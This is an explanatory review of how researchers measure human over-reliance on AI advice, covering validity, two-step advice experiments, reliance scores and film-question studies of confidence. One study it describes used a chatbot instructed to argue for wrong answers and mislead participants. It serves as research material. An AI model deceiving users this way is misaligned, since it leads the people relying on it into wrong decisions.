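# Measuring over-reliance on AI advice, in the laboratory and at work

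## What over-reliance is and what it means to validate a measure of it

Over-reliance on AI means accepting advice from an AI system when that advice is wrong. Researchers measure it mostly in short experiments in which students or paid volunteers answer questions with advice from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong. Doctors, social workers, judges and programmers now take advice from AI systems at work, where their mistakes have consequences that wrong answers in an experiment don't have. Whether the experiments predict what these people do at work depends partly on what the scores measure.

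A British case from October 2025 gives an instance of the behaviour. West Midlands Police sent a written report on an upcoming football match, Aston Villa against Maccabi Tel Aviv, to the local safety advisory group, which advises on the risks of public events. According to the report, the Israeli club had last played in the UK in November 2023, against West Ham United. No such match took place. The Chief Inspector of Constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported that one interviewee put the error down to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, although the force had denied using AI to prepare the report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the force had failed to do even basic checks on the information it received, some of it false and AI-generated. (The group had advised against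 admitting the away fans eight days before it received the report, so the report did not prompt that advice.)

The case shows one AI error that staff accepted, but it can't give us a rate, because there is no count of the AI answers that staff checked and threw out, or of the correct ones they ignored. Researchers run experiments largely to get these counts.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

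Over-reliance is a behaviour, as opposed to a feeling or an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in treating it this way. The paper's definition also covers handing a task to a system that should not have it. Most experiments test only the narrower behaviour of accepting or rejecting a piece of advice.

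Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting correct AI advice. The two need to be measured separately because a person who rejects all advice never over-relies but loses all the benefit of the system. The same person can also over-rely and under-rely within a few hours.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgment. It is one possible cause of over-reliance. A newcomer who knows nothing about a subject and accepts a wrong answer has over-relied, but has not set aside any better evidence. Other biases can also lead people to accept a wrong answer. In the police case, Cooke attributed the slant of the force's assessment to confirmation bias about the visiting fans. People with a settled view may accept a convenient claim without checking it, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague.

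### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, roughly the expectation that it will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. People tend to rely more on systems they trust, but trust only partly predicts reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust-type questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency.

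Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a wider gap. They had psychology students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group of 37 students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against the student's own answer, and 61% of the group switched to its answer. Afterwards the group gave it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, which the study measured by asking how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. The result shows that people can follow an adviser they think poorly of, but the 61% is not a rate of over-reliance, because the chatbot's fifth answer was right for about half of the participants.

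Interviews provide similar evidence. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students told researchers that AI systems hallucinate, reason shallowly and are weak at mathematics, yet they relied on these systems heavily, apparently partly because a chatbot is socially easier to approach than a human expert. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) (XAI means explainable AI) lists workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the other influences on reliance. Some people have no choice because their employer has installed the system and expects them to use it.

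A trust survey cannot replace a record of behaviour in measuring over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reaches this conclusion from a review of 22 experiments. A person may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, and the rating does not show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

### Where the research came from

Researchers studied over-reliance on automated machinery well before anyone studied AI advice in its present form. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied pilots in simulated cockpits and students doing simpler flight tasks, and coined the term "automation bias". They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no prompt. Researchers usually describe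 over-reliance as commission, but omission matters wherever the absence of a prompt amounts to advice, as when a program marks nothing on an X-ray. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

A separate line of psychology research studied advice from other people. In its standard set-up, a "judge" makes a decision, an "advisor" offers an opinion, and the researcher records how closely the judge follows it. In Jones and colleagues' summary, the main result is that people rely more on advisors who have been accurate in the past, and in some experiments they adjusted their reliance even when nobody told them the correct answers. Studies of AI advice later adopted this design, usually with the judge answering once before the advice and once after it.

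Those studies multiplied around 2020. The typical system then returned a single label or score, such as whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, catalogued the tasks, which ranged from loan approval and cancer images to choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. Not all the results pointed to over-reliance. Some experiments found "algorithm aversion", in which people avoided a system after seeing it make a mistake, and others found that people preferred a machine's advice to a human's.

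A chatbot can argue for its advice and answer objections, but early experiments with language models kept the older format and asked people to judge factual statements true or false. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a full conversation with a single line stating the chatbot's answer. All participants had first answered the final question correctly and with confidence, and the advice on it was always wrong. Among those whose adviser had been right four times in a row, with the correct answer shown each time, 25% followed the wrong advice when it was a single line and 67% did so after a conversation. Scores from older studies, in which the advice was only a label, may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat chatbots.

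### Accepted errors and spoiled decisions

Acceptance given error is the share of wrong AI suggestions that people accept. The 67% above is an example. It differs from the share of all decisions that accepted errors spoil, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong:

*share of decisions spoiled = AI error rate × acceptance given error*

Suppose a clerk decides 1,000 applications with an AI suggestion on each, first with an older system and then with a better one.

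| | AI error rate | Wrong suggestions | Acceptance given error | Decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 10% | 100 | 40% | 40 (4%) |
| Newer system | 2% | 20 | 80% | 16 (1.6%) |

With the newer system, the clerk accepts wrong suggestions at twice the rate but makes fewer than half as many mistakes. A researcher can therefore correctly report that over-reliance has doubled, while a manager correctly reports that mistakes have fallen.

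Experiments can supply only one of the two factors, acceptance given error, which is how often people accept advice when it is wrong. The researcher chooses the other, the error rate, and often sets it high so that people meet enough wrong advice to measure. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot was wrong in none, half or all of the opening rounds. The share of decisions spoiled in such an experiment therefore depends on the design. Acceptance given error might carry over to a workplace, where someone could multiply it by the error rate of the system in use.

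That multiplication is only a rough guide, because the two factors influence each other. Among participants who talked with the chatbot and saw the correct answers, 67% accepted its final wrong answer when all its earlier answers had been right, compared with 21% when they had all been wrong. People may therefore be more likely to accept an error from a system that is seldom wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a more capable system's errors are harder to spot because its output is more convincing. An error-acceptance rate measured in the laboratory with an AI that is wrong half the time could be too low for one that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

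The formula also counts every accepted error, including those the person would have made alone, and leaves out the mistakes that good advice prevents. To find out whether a system improves decisions overall, researchers also need to compare its users with people working without it.

### Acceptance, confidence and mind attribution

Accepting wrong advice affects decisions directly, because the person adopts the wrong answer. Researchers also measure two things that affect decisions less directly.

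A person who accepts a wrong answer from an AI and feels sure of it has less reason to check it, ask a colleague or leave the question open. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who received mostly wrong AI advice chose "I don't know" less often, made more errors and reported higher confidence. Misplaced confidence could therefore do harm at work even if the number of accepted errors stays the same.

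The other is mind attribution, a person's belief that a system has mental capacities such as reasoning or feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues note that empathetic replies and social pleasantries can lead users to credit a system with more agency and competence than it has. Someone who believes that a chatbot reasons may assume that it has already checked its answer. Someone who believes that it has intentions may watch for deceit and overlook plain error. Students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues had trouble telling error from deceit. The consistently wrong chatbot had been instructed to mislead them, and they rated it 5.7 out of 7 for being mistaken and 5.9 for being under instructions to mislead. Mind attribution harms a decision only if it changes what people accept or check, and that effect needs separate evidence.

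### Three kinds of validity

Validating a measure means showing that it supports the conclusions people draw from it. A laboratory score for over-reliance has to pass three tests, and passing one does not guarantee passing the others.

**Construct validity** concerns whether the score captures over-reliance. The most common threat is coincidence, since a participant who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have made the mistake independently. Raees and Papangelis show that the field's definitions treat such cases differently. The traditional definition counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, while a newer one leaves out cases in which the person was already wrong. Recording an answer before the advice arrives helps to distinguish reliance from coincidence, and 20 of their 22 studies did this. Guessing is another threat. Jones and colleagues estimated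 that about 40% of participants in their first experiment would have switched sides on the last question by chance, because they had barely held a view on it. Good evidence of construct validity would therefore include a first answer or a comparison group without advice, an allowance for guessing, and signs that the score falls when people check what they accept.

**Criterion validity** concerns whether a score predicts the real outcome it stands for, in this case the acceptance of wrong AI advice at work. The most direct evidence would come from measuring the same people in both settings. If the radiologists who accept the most wrong suggestions in a test also accept the most in the clinic, the test has criterion validity for radiologists. Weaker evidence would come from comparing conditions instead of people, for instance by checking whether the screen design that produces the fewest accepted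 errors in the laboratory also does so in practice. Both require someone to establish which of the AI's suggestions at work were wrong, and ordinary records seldom contain that information. Chat logs, for example, record what users type next but little about their private beliefs and later decisions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes.

**External validity** concerns whether a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. Existing studies offer little evidence of it. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Lai and colleagues note that artificial tasks give researchers close control but may produce results that do not generalise. Feedback also differs, since Jones and colleagues showed some participants the right answer within minutes, whereas a doctor or a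 bail judge may wait months for it or never receive it. Establishing external validity requires repeating the same measurement with professionals, on real cases, at realistic error rates and with something at stake.

A finding can have external validity even if the score behind it lacks criterion validity. Radiologists as a group might accept wrong suggestions about as often as students do, so the average would hold, while an individual radiologist's test score did not predict that person's errors in the clinic. That average is enough for a hospital that wants a general warning about AI advice, but a hospital that wants to use the test to decide who should work with the system also needs each person's score to predict their errors.

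## The two-step advice experiment and its scores

Most scores for over-reliance come from two-step experiments, in which people answer a question, see advice, and may then change their answer. The same answers can indicate heavy or mild over-reliance, depending on which score a researcher uses.

### One trial

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical version online with 200 paid volunteers. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers knew the right answers because crowd workers had written the fake reviews for an earlier dataset. Each trial had three steps:

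1. The participant read a review without advice, chose "genuine" or "fake", and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale.
2. The AI's prediction appeared on the screen. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the prediction.
3. The participant kept or changed the answer and rated their confidence again.

Participants practised on two reviews with feedback, then got no feedback on the 16 that counted. They earned €5.83 for taking part and 12 cents for each correct decision. The AI was a text classifier with 86% accuracy, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on eight of the 16.

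### Eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers disagree about which of these count as over-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis sort their views into three groups.

Under the traditional view, only the advice and the final answer matter. A wrong final answer after wrong advice is over-reliance, and a wrong final answer after right advice is under-reliance.

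The appropriateness view covers only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. Schemmer and colleagues developed it from a proposal in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). They argue that when the advice matches a person's first answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They also see an ethical difference between advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that confirms a wrong answer the person already had.

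Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) present the dominance view in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. It concerns how a system influences human judgment, for better or worse. They call the harmful influence automation bias and the helpful influence algorithm appreciation. They label all eight combinations, but some of the labels are confusing. For instance, "beneficial over-reliance" means dropping a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which most people would call good use of advice.

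Suppose a person makes 100 decisions, each with two options, and the AI's advice is right in 80 of them. In those 80, the person's first answer is right 58 times and wrong 22 times, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 22. In the 20 decisions where the advice is wrong, the person's first answer is right 12 times and wrong 8 times, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 5 of the 12. The person never changes a first answer that matches the AI's.

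| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Detrimental self-reliance | 7 |
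| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
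| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 58 |

By the traditional count, the person over-relied in 13 of the 20 decisions with wrong advice, or 65%. The appropriateness count excludes the eight decisions in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, leaving 5 of 12, or 42%. An appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis gives a formula that divides the same five switches by all 34 disagreements, giving 15%. Rates of "over-reliance" from different papers therefore can't be compared without first checking their denominators.

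The traditional figure, acceptance given error, includes all 13 mistakes, which suits a manager who wants to know how many AI errors get past a human check. Measuring how much harm the advice caused requires counting only the five, because the person who received it would have made the other eight mistakes alone.

### The scores and their formulas

The simplest score is the agreement fraction:

*agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions*

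In the example, the agreement rate is 86%. However, the person already agreed with the AI in 66 of those 86 decisions before seeing its advice, so most of the agreement is not evidence of reliance.

The switch fraction, or advice-taking rate, covers only the disagreements:

*switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differ from the advice*

The person switched in 20 of 34 disagreements, or 59%. This score isolates changes of mind but does not show whether they were improvements. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, split the disagreements according to who was right:

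*RAIR = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice*

*RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice*

Here RAIR is 15/22, or 68%, and RSR is 7/12, or 58%. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Over-reliance by the appropriateness count is 100% minus RSR. Later papers, such as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), have adopted both measures.

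When a question has more than two options, a person and an AI can give different wrong answers. If the person then switches to the AI's answer, the case adds to the switch fraction but is left out of both RAIR and RSR.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|*

If a person values a house at £200,000, the AI advises £300,000 and the person settles on £250,000, the weight is 0.5. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because the formula uses absolute distances, a person who moved away from the advice to £150,000 would also score 0.5, so researchers need to check the direction separately. Like the switch fraction, the weight does not measure how good the advice was.

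None of these scores is the same as accuracy. The person in the example was right 70 times alone and 80 times with advice, while the AI was also right 80 times. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for the person to improve on the AI:

*RSR × cases with a right first answer and wrong advice > (1 − RAIR) × cases with a wrong first answer and right advice*

The left side counts the AI errors the person catches, and the right side counts the good suggestions the person rejects. Both equal seven here, so the person's review produced the same number of correct decisions as accepting every suggestion would have.

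Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence* that RAIR and RSR are also imprecise because they are calculated from few cases. In the example, RSR is based on 12 decisions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 32% to 81%. Short experiments make this worse. Each hotel-review participant saw eight wrong predictions, and participants' initial answers were right for a little over half of all reviews, so one person's RSR would be based on four or five answers. That may be enough for an average over 100 people, but it is far too little to identify the individuals who over-rely.

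Campagner and colleagues propose odds ratios that use all decisions as the base. Their score for self-anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to one's own answer, divides the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice by the odds of giving it up. In the example this is (7/93) ÷ (15/85), or 0.43. A value above 1 would mean that the person kept wrong answers more often than they switched. Using all decisions as the base does not add evidence, because the 0.43 still depends on the 22 decisions in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, and found a self-anchoring score of 6.94 for MRI scans. This bias is not visible in the overall rate of agreement with the AI, which reached 81% across the studies.

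### How often people follow advice and how well they judge it

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition mixes how often people follow advice with how well they can tell good advice from bad. Someone who has good reason to think that an AI is right nine times in ten, and sees nothing unusual about the case at hand, makes a sensible choice by accepting its advice. But under the usual definition, that choice is over-reliance if the advice turns out to be wrong.

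A high RAIR or a high RSR does not by itself show that a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows advice at random in 90% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 90% and an RSR of about 10%, while someone who follows it at random in 10% of disagreements will score about 10% and 90%. It is more useful to compare how often a person follows right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. In the worked example these rates are 68% and 42%, so the person has some ability to tell the two apart.

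In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw only the AI's prediction had an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. This means they followed right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and wrong advice in 28%, so they were mostly reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw the highlighted words followed right advice in 39% of the relevant cases and wrong advice in 31%. Highlighting may have helped them to judge the advice a little, although the rise in RAIR was borderline significant and the change in RSR was not significant.

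This matters for research on explanations, which designers often add to AI advice hoping people will judge it better. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. One would expect this pattern if examples make people follow the AI more often, whether or not it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it found no sign that they increased acceptance of correct advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than wrong, such a score can rise merely because people follow the AI more.

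### Separating the two losses

Guo and colleagues separate the two problems by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker. In each disagreement, the ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's, using everything visible in the case to work out which is more likely to be right. A second ideal decision-maker has the same knowledge but must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. For the worked example, the simplest version of their method gives these results:

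| Decision-maker | Symbol | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the person alone and the AI alone | R₀ | 80 |
| The real person with advice | B | 80 |
| The ideal, limited to following the AI in 20 of the 34 disagreements | Rₘ | 90 |
| The ideal, free to choose | R | 92 |

The ideal reaches 92 because one side is right in every disagreement, and only the eight decisions in which both are wrong are beyond rescue. It follows the AI in 22 disagreements. If it may follow in only 20, it has to turn down two good suggestions, which leaves 90. The two losses are then shares of the improvement that was possible:

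*reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀) = 2/12 = 17%*

*discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = 10/12 = 83%*

Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often than is ideal, and under-reliance as following it less often. By this definition the person under-relies slightly, switching 20 times when the ideal is 22, even though they accepted 65% of the wrong suggestions. A manager who saw only the 65% might tell the person to be more sceptical. That would help only if the person also got better at spotting bad suggestions, because nearly all the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

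The figure of 92 is an upper bound because it is based on an ideal decision-maker who can foresee every error, including those that leave no visible trace. To get a lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, estimate how often the AI and the people are right within each group, and check the estimates on data they set aside.

This framework requires more data than the three answers and the truth that a standard two-step study records. Researchers also need a record of everything the participant could see in each case, including any explanation, and a value for each possible outcome. They need enough decisions on the same or similar cases to estimate who was likely to be right. In the illustration by Guo and colleagues, 200 people judge 20 defendants each, for 4,000 decisions in total. The framework also assumes that people form their own view before they see the advice and then actually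 consider it. It doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where people often settle between their own figure and the AI's.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed earlier experiments to show why the separation matters. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from the law-school admission test and suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The re-analysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this explained little of their loss, most of which came from poor discrimination. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. Such an experiment is unlikely to show people improving on the AI, whatever explanations they see.

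### How the experiment changes behaviour

The people and tasks in these experiments differ considerably from those at work. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Nearly all used lay people and the two-step form, and about a third simulated the AI. The average experiment had 309 participants, and the tasks included naming birds, solving mazes and predicting people's incomes. In about 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. These counts probably make the field look better than it is, because the review left out studies that reported only agreement or switching.

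People who have already studied a case and given an answer may treat advice differently from people who see the case and the advice together. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer changes the task, and that it may have lowered their participants' RAIR by making them cling to that answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it straight away. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the experiment and found some evidence that those who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. A two-step experiment may therefore understate over-reliance in a workplace where the advice arrives with the case.

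Many workplaces are like this, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. They use a simpler scheme that requires no first answer and records only whether people accept or override each suggestion:

*final accuracy = right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions overridden*

In the example, that is 73 + 7, or 80 out of 100. An employer could apply this scheme to ordinary work records if someone later establishes the correct answers, but it can't distinguish decisions that the advice influenced from those that merely matched it. RAIR and RSR distinguish them better, but they require the person's answer before seeing the advice, which most workplaces never collect. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating that answer with a model trained on decisions people made without AI, though the estimate would still be a guess about what a particular person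 would have decided.

The hotel-review participants could earn at most €1.92 in bonuses. Raising their accuracy by 10 percentage points would have earned them about 19 cents, which is a weak reason to reread a review. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weighed the effort of checking against its benefit, and over-relied less when a right answer was worth more. Low pay could therefore make the experiment overstate over-reliance among professionals with a lot to lose. The experiment could also understate over-reliance among employees with a long queue and no reward for catching errors, since they have less reason to check than a participant who earns something for each correct answer.

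When participants are paid by the question, they also lose the same amount for every mistake. In medicine, missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so a doctor may reasonably accept a doubtful warning from an AI. Guo and colleagues point out that an analysis can go wrong if the researcher values the outcomes differently from the participant. A score based on the number of correct answers would count the doctor's caution as over-reliance whenever the warning proved false.

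Researchers choose high error rates so that enough decisions count towards RSR. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the person's first answer is right in 60% of those, only about 12 in 1,000 decisions count. But people may become wary of an AI that keeps making mistakes, as participants did in the study by Jones and colleagues when they saw the correct answers. Withholding feedback, as Schemmer and colleagues did, reduces this learning but may not prevent it. Their participants probably disagreed with the AI on about half of the reviews, and that alone could make a person doubt it.

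The kind of error matters as well as the number. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to spot, from random errors, which nobody can detect. If a simulated AI's errors are more obvious or more arbitrary than those of a real system, its users' RSR would be a poor measure of whether they would catch the real system's mistakes.

### Why conversation breaks the design

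The two-step experiment needs a clear moment when the advice arrives. Conversation with a language model often has no such moment, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. A user asks a question, reads the reply, then rephrases the question and asks again. By the time the user settles on an answer, the model may already have influenced how they frame the problem and which options they consider. A researcher who compares the user's first and last answers can see that the answer changed, but not which part of the conversation changed it.

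A long reply can also be right in some places and wrong in others. A user might accept the model's argument but reject its recommendation, or keep a paragraph but delete a false claim in it. The agreement and switch fractions don't capture this partial acceptance. Questions about relationships or careers may have no right answer, in which case RAIR and RSR are meaningless.

Some of the design survives if the question has a single right answer, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Comparing the answers before and after a conversation captures its overall effect, but this doesn't extend to drafting a report or planning a project. For such uses Ibrahim and colleagues propose other measures:

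| Feature of language-model use | Problem for the older scores | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Many turns | There is no single decision point | How much users adopt over a session; an influence score for each turn |
| Long replies that are partly right | People accept some parts and reject others | Amount of editing between draft and final text; similarity in meaning; acceptance of each component |
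| Use for many kinds of task | Success differs from task to task | Whether the user completed the task, with later follow-up |
| Subjective questions | There is no right answer | Whether users reach their goals, their well-being and their later behaviour |
| Fluent, persuasive replies | Users may mistake polish for correctness | Reliance compared with actual correctness; how often users check, tested with planted errors |

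Some of these proposals bring back old problems. The amount of editing shows how much of the model's text a user kept, but a user may keep text because it is good. Like the agreement fraction, the amount of editing measures over-reliance only if someone establishes which parts of the text were wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest defining over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. Researchers can measure this even when no answer is plainly right, though the measurement may come days or weeks after the conversation. But results don't always reflect the quality of the advice. A person who follows sound career advice and then loses the job in a recession has not over-relied in any useful sense. To separate bad luck from bad judgment, researchers would need to estimate what would have happened without the advice, for instance by randomly assigning some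 people to work without the model.

Records of checking may be easier to collect because they don't require a first answer from the user. Researchers can log whether users open the sources that a chatbot cites or ask follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of over-reliance even when the older scores look acceptable. Opening a source does not prove that the user read it or would have noticed an error in it, so planted errors remain useful even in studies of conversation.

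## Confidence after wrong advice: the film-question experiments

Reliance scores do not measure how sure people are of the answers they accept, so researchers ask participants to rate their confidence, usually from 0 to 100. They then compare each rating with whether the answer was correct.

### How researchers score confidence

The simplest score is overconfidence:

*overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct*

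Someone who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. A negative score means underconfidence.

An average can hide mistakes that cancel out, such as too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones. A calibration curve shows them. The researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the share that are correct in each group. A well-calibrated person is right on about 30% of the answers they give at 30% confidence and about 90% of those they give at 90%.

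Metacognitive sensitivity is the separate skill of telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence ratings were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer had a higher rating than every wrong one.

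Suppose three people each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

| Person | Confidence ratings | Average confidence | Overconfidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 answers (60 right) | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 60% | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 100% on 50 answers (45 right), 80% on 50 (15 right) | 90% | 30 points | 0.81 |

Person A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to check. Person C is badly overconfident but could find 35 of the 40 mistakes by rechecking the 50 answers with the lower rating. An employer who relies on staff to know when they need a second opinion may therefore care more about sensitivity than about overconfidence. The adviser's sensitivity matters too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's stated confidence separated its right answers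 from its wrong ones more clearly.

### Five experiments with film questions

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro studied whether AI advice changes people's decision to answer a question at all. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers picked details that seldom appear in online text so that the AI, a language model named Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers.

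In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies instead showed one of three recorded answers to each question. Two of the 18 recorded answers (a white uniform and a green turtle) match answers the researchers accepted as correct, so a participant who copied every suggestion would have scored about 11% on average.

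Two of the researchers read the responses and classified blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as declining to answer. A hedged guess such as "green?" counted as an answer, so the measure misses milder doubt. In half of the groups in Studies 2 to 4, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | AI advice | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
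|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | On request | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b (310) | On request | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 (812) | On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | Always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
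| 4 | Always shown | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every study, access to AI almost eliminated declining to answer. It made little difference whether people had to ask for the advice or, as in Study 4, saw it automatically, like a summary above search results. When nothing was at stake, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and they scored close to what they would have scored by copying the advice.

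Unlike in two-step experiments, nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the design can't identify the individuals who gave up a correct answer. But because people were assigned to groups at random, those with AI would presumably have got about 28% right on their own. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

When a wrong answer carries no penalty, copying a suggestion makes sense even for someone who doubts it, so the versions with stakes are more informative. Under their payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI still declined at most 8% of the questions. At the average rates in Study 2, a participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions and one without AI about 7 cents, while anyone who declined all six would have lost nothing. Participants with AI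 were too confident in their answers, but given the confidence they reported, 73.5 on average, answering was the right choice.

Financial stakes changed behaviour somewhat. In Study 3, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 otherwise. Stakes raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points among people with AI in all three studies, but among people without AI they did so only in Study 2.

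Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, and that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. None of the three studies showed this interaction, though the result depends partly on the scale. In Study 3, stakes raised declining by similar amounts in absolute terms, 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. In relative terms, declining rose by about a quarter without AI and more than fourfold with it, from 1.7% to 7.8%, which is the opposite of what they predicted.

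### Overconfidence with and without AI

Only Study 2 asked about confidence. Participants gave a rating after every question, whether or not they had answered it, so the averages should cover all six questions. The figures for correctness also appear to be shares of all six, with a declined question counting as not correct, although the methods do not spell this out. On that reading, overconfidence in the groups without stakes was:

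*without AI: 29.6 − 27.6 = 2 points*

*with AI: 75.9 − 10.0 = 66 points*

If correctness were measured only on the questions people answered, overconfidence without AI would be about 7 points. The figure with AI would hardly change, because those participants answered nearly every question. With stakes, the figures are 4 points without AI and 56 points with it.

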